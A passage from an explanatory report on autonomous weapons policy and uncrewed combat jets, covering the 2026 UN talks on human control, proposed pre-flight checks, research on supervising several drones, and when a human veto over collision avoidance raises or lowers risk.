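The transcript of that debate, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), suggests that the sides were closer than their slogans made them seem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which supports a binding treaty, said that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself. Singapore opposed wording that seemed to require constant control, because a person can't usefully intervene when an air-defence system has only seconds to act. They disagreed more sharply over whether the practical safeguards are compulsory. The ICRC said they all were, while Canada didn't regard them as existing obligations or as requirements that must all be met together.

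One safeguard that bears on collisions is an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep this assurance, along with the ability to deactivate the system. Turkey said it understood the relevant paragraph to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within parameters a human had already authorised. After the adoption, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the points that still needed work.

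Turkey's interpretation is sensible for flight. A route and a height are mission parameters in the ordinary sense. A jet that needs human permission to leave its route can't avoid another aeroplane while its link is down. A better rule would let the software leave the route to avoid traffic but not to look for a new target.

### A large majority and a two-year extension

On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The vote took place in the First Committee, where all members of the General Assembly deal with disarmament. The full Assembly normally votes again in December, and its resolutions on such matters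 don't bind states.

The convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to "seize this moment" and move towards binding rules, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November, and the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

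News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group of experts can now develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes beyond discussion but isn't a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate".

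### A treaty, national rules or more autonomy

The best argument for a treaty is that general law leaves each government to decide how much control is enough. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine international law. With a treaty, a government that restrains its forces would at least know that others had accepted the same limits. Guterres, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, South Africa, Switzerland and the seven countries behind the November proposal want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft.

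The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it could be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC also wanted to keep the July draft's requirements for realistic testing and predictable, traceable behaviour. Those requirements would help investigators after a collision too, if the same software flew the aircraft and chose its targets.

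The main weakness of a treaty requiring human control is that compliance is hard to verify. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in whether their software lets them choose their own targets. Hindustan Times points out that inspectors would probably have to recover the evidence from wreckage.

Supporters of national rules argue that the law of armed conflict already applies in full, and that each state knows its own weapons best. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. Turkey said the Geneva text should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of regulation that around 100 countries had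 backed. The United States has proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding agreement, according to Excélsior. It also wants states to voluntarily share information about how they apply existing law.

Governments can make national rules faster than international ones. The experts needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on a nonbinding text, whereas the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive. But a government can weaken a national rule just as quickly, and people in other countries have no say in it.

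The case for more autonomy is strongest where people are too slow or can't communicate with the aircraft. Singapore's example of air defence is hard to dispute. Russia goes further and says autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, but it gave the meeting no figures. Along the front in Ukraine, jamming defeats many radio-controlled drones, so both sides use software to fly the last few seconds of an attack. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human still decides to use this technology. Ukraine was also among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

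Jamming is a good reason to let an aircraft avoid traffic by itself. It is a much weaker reason to let a weapon choose whom to kill, because the usual benefit is a more effective attack, not greater safety for bystanders. A government can consistently require a human decision for every use of force and also want software to avoid other aircraft without human approval.

For collisions, each state should start with national flight rules, because the Chicago Convention already makes it responsible for regulating its own military aircraft with due regard for civil ones. A weapons treaty could be worth having for other reasons, but it probably wouldn't address collisions.

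### Six checks before a flight

An armed force can turn the general principle into six checks. Aviv Bar Zohar, who is developing a model for the lawful use of autonomous weapons, writes that formal approval means little unless the person giving it has the time, information and ability to make a reasoned decision. The same is true of a supervisor with formal control of a jet.

| Check | What the armed force should show | Sample case |
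|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Nearly all trained supervisors can act in time when an alert surprises them | Fails if the alert is vague; doubtful even if it is clear |
| Information shown | The display gives the other aircraft's position and course, and warns if the software is ignoring a possible threat | Fails while the link is down; afterwards it depends on the alert |
| Aircraft per supervisor | Supervisors cope in trials when several aircraft need help at once | Passes with one jet; probably fails with four |
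| Area and duration | The jet stays where its sensors are good enough, and has a time limit for flying without a link | Fails, because the route led a jet with a known weakness among light aircraft |
| Behaviour after lost link | The stored route is correct, and the jet avoids traffic without help | Fails on both the height and the discarded track |
| Records | The log keeps every detection, command and alert, including detections that the software discards | Passes only if the log kept the discarded detection |

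Tests of whether a supervisor has time to intervene need to measure how much response times vary, as well as the average. In the earlier calculation, a supervisor with a clear alert could get the jet to respond after 7.9 seconds, compared with the FAA's 12.5-second estimate for a pilot who has to spot the other aircraft first. The jet had to start climbing within about 9.5 seconds to pass 100 feet above the aeroplane, because an extra 1 g takes 2.5 seconds to lift it that far. If response times in trials followed a bell curve with an average of 7.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about 3 in 10 attempts would be too late, even though the average response would be in time.

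The information check requires designers to limit what the display shows. Showing every radar return that the software had rejected would fill the supervisor's screen with birds and rain. The software could instead show only rejected tracks that would pass dangerously close if they turned out to be aircraft. In simulated drone flights, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms made people less willing to respond to alerts, while missed warnings made them watch the instruments at the expense of other tasks. Sounding an alert for every flock of birds can therefore make the supervisor less willing to respond when the alert is for an aeroplane.

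Planners can estimate how much risk they would remove by limiting how long a jet may fly without a control link. A jet loses well clear horizontally with anything that comes within 4,000 feet on either side, so its path is a band about 1.3 nautical miles wide. At 400 knots, it sweeps roughly 527 square nautical miles in an hour. If there is one light aeroplane near its height in every 1,000 square nautical miles, and the aeroplanes hardly move, the jet would have about 0.53 such encounters on average in an hour without a link. A 10-minute limit would reduce that to 0.09. The real figures would be higher because the aeroplanes are moving too, but the expected number still rises in proportion to the time without a link.

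The jet must also have a suitable landing place or an empty area within reach when the time limit runs out, because ending the flight over a town would only move the danger to people on the ground.

If the jet lost its link, it could alert controllers with a special transponder code, such as the 7400 that American drones use. Controllers could then move other traffic out of its way, although they couldn't warn an aeroplane they had no radio contact with. When the link returns, the software should keep control until the supervisor confirms that they are ready, which would have avoided the sudden handover at Kanoya.

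Good records can't make up for a failure in another check, because they help the family after a collision but don't keep the two aircraft apart. In shared airspace, the jet should pass the checks on area and lost-link behaviour without relying on the supervisor, who can do nothing during a lost link. A named duty holder can inspect the route and the sensor's limits days before the flight, rather than in the 12 seconds available to react during it.

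### What experiments say about supervising several aircraft

Robotics researchers sometimes use a figure called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. They divide the time a vehicle can safely go without attention by the time each session of attention takes, then add one. If a jet needs 30 seconds of attention and can then go 570 seconds without it, the fan-out is 570 ÷ 30 + 1, or 20 jets. Such a jet needs attention 5 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier.

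Twenty jets would keep the supervisor busy every second, and the arrangement would work only if no two jets needed attention at once. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested a more realistic limit by having 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance falls once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

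For the jets in this example, a limit of 70 per cent would allow 14 per supervisor. But if the jets' demands were independent, then whenever one raised an alert, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one of the other 13 also needed attention. That risk might be acceptable when the supervisor is choosing a search area, but 14 jets are far too many if the supervisor has to prevent a collision within seconds.

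In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared three ways of dividing work between people and software. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones looking for targets. The software either proposed an action and waited for approval, acted unless the person objected, or left the person to do the work manually. Waiting for approval had clear advantages for performance. This is good evidence for requiring human approval when there is time to think, but the participants weren't trying to avoid a collision with a broken communications link.

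Automation can also free people to do other work. Dixon, Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones in 2005. An autopilot and audible alerts each improved overall performance by reducing interference between tasks. So requiring supervisors to steer by hand might give them more control over the flight path but leave them less attention for other tasks.

People stop checking automation when it is reliable. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while automation monitored the engines. Participants noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when it had been consistently reliable, compared with about 82 per cent when its reliability had varied. People whose only job was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

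The participants weren't professional pilots, and the simulator was much simpler than a military console. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about letting a fighter pilot supervise a drone while flying another aircraft, because the pilot has other tasks and the drone may work properly for months before it fails. None of these experiments tested a collaborative combat aircraft, so the Air Force would need its own trials with rare, unannounced faults before relying on a ratio such as one supervisor for four jets.

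### When a human veto makes a collision more likely

Requiring human permission is usually safe when the decision is whether to fire a weapon, but it can be deadly when the decision is whether to avoid a collision. If the person refuses or can't be reached, the weapon doesn't fire, but two aircraft on a collision course stay on it.

Automatic systems and human controllers can give conflicting instructions even when pilots are on board, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. The crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner received an automatic collision-avoidance instruction to climb, but a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. A cargo Boeing 757 was also descending, following the instruction from its own system, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that pilots must follow the automatic instruction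 when it conflicts with a controller's.

The US Air Force already lets software take control in some emergencies. Since 2014 it has fitted F-16s with a system that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up if it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a hard turn. Avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding another aircraft, which can manoeuvre, but the case shows that requiring human approval doesn't always make flying safer.

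A supervisor's veto can reduce near collisions if the supervisor is accurate enough, but it can also increase them. Suppose software faces 1,000 dangerous encounters and chooses the right manoeuvre in 980, and each of its 20 mistakes would lead to a near collision. A supervisor who corrects half of the mistakes prevents 10 near collisions. If the same supervisor also cancels 3 per cent of the 980 good manoeuvres, and each cancellation leads to a near collision, the veto causes about 29, and the total rises from 20 to about 39.

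The veto would reduce the total only if the supervisor cancelled fewer than about 1 in 100 good manoeuvres. Better software makes this harder. If the software made only 2 mistakes in 1,000 encounters and the supervisor caught half of them, the veto would do more harm than good once the supervisor cancelled more than about 1 in 1,000 good manoeuvres.

It makes sense to let supervisors order an avoiding manoeuvre at any time, but not cancel one in the last few seconds unless trials show that their cancellations help. Because the software might turn one aircraft into another's path, as some systems do in simulations, designers should test the manoeuvres thoroughly and keep an override for when there is enough time to use it well. People should also keep every veto they can exercise without hurry, such as refusing a launch, closing a route or ordering the aircraft home.

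If the software in the sample case had kept the aeroplane's track but needed the supervisor's permission to turn, it would have detected the danger 55 seconds before impact and then waited 43 seconds for the link to return. With 12 seconds left, the surprised supervisor would have had to decide whether to approve a turn that the software could have made by itself at the start.
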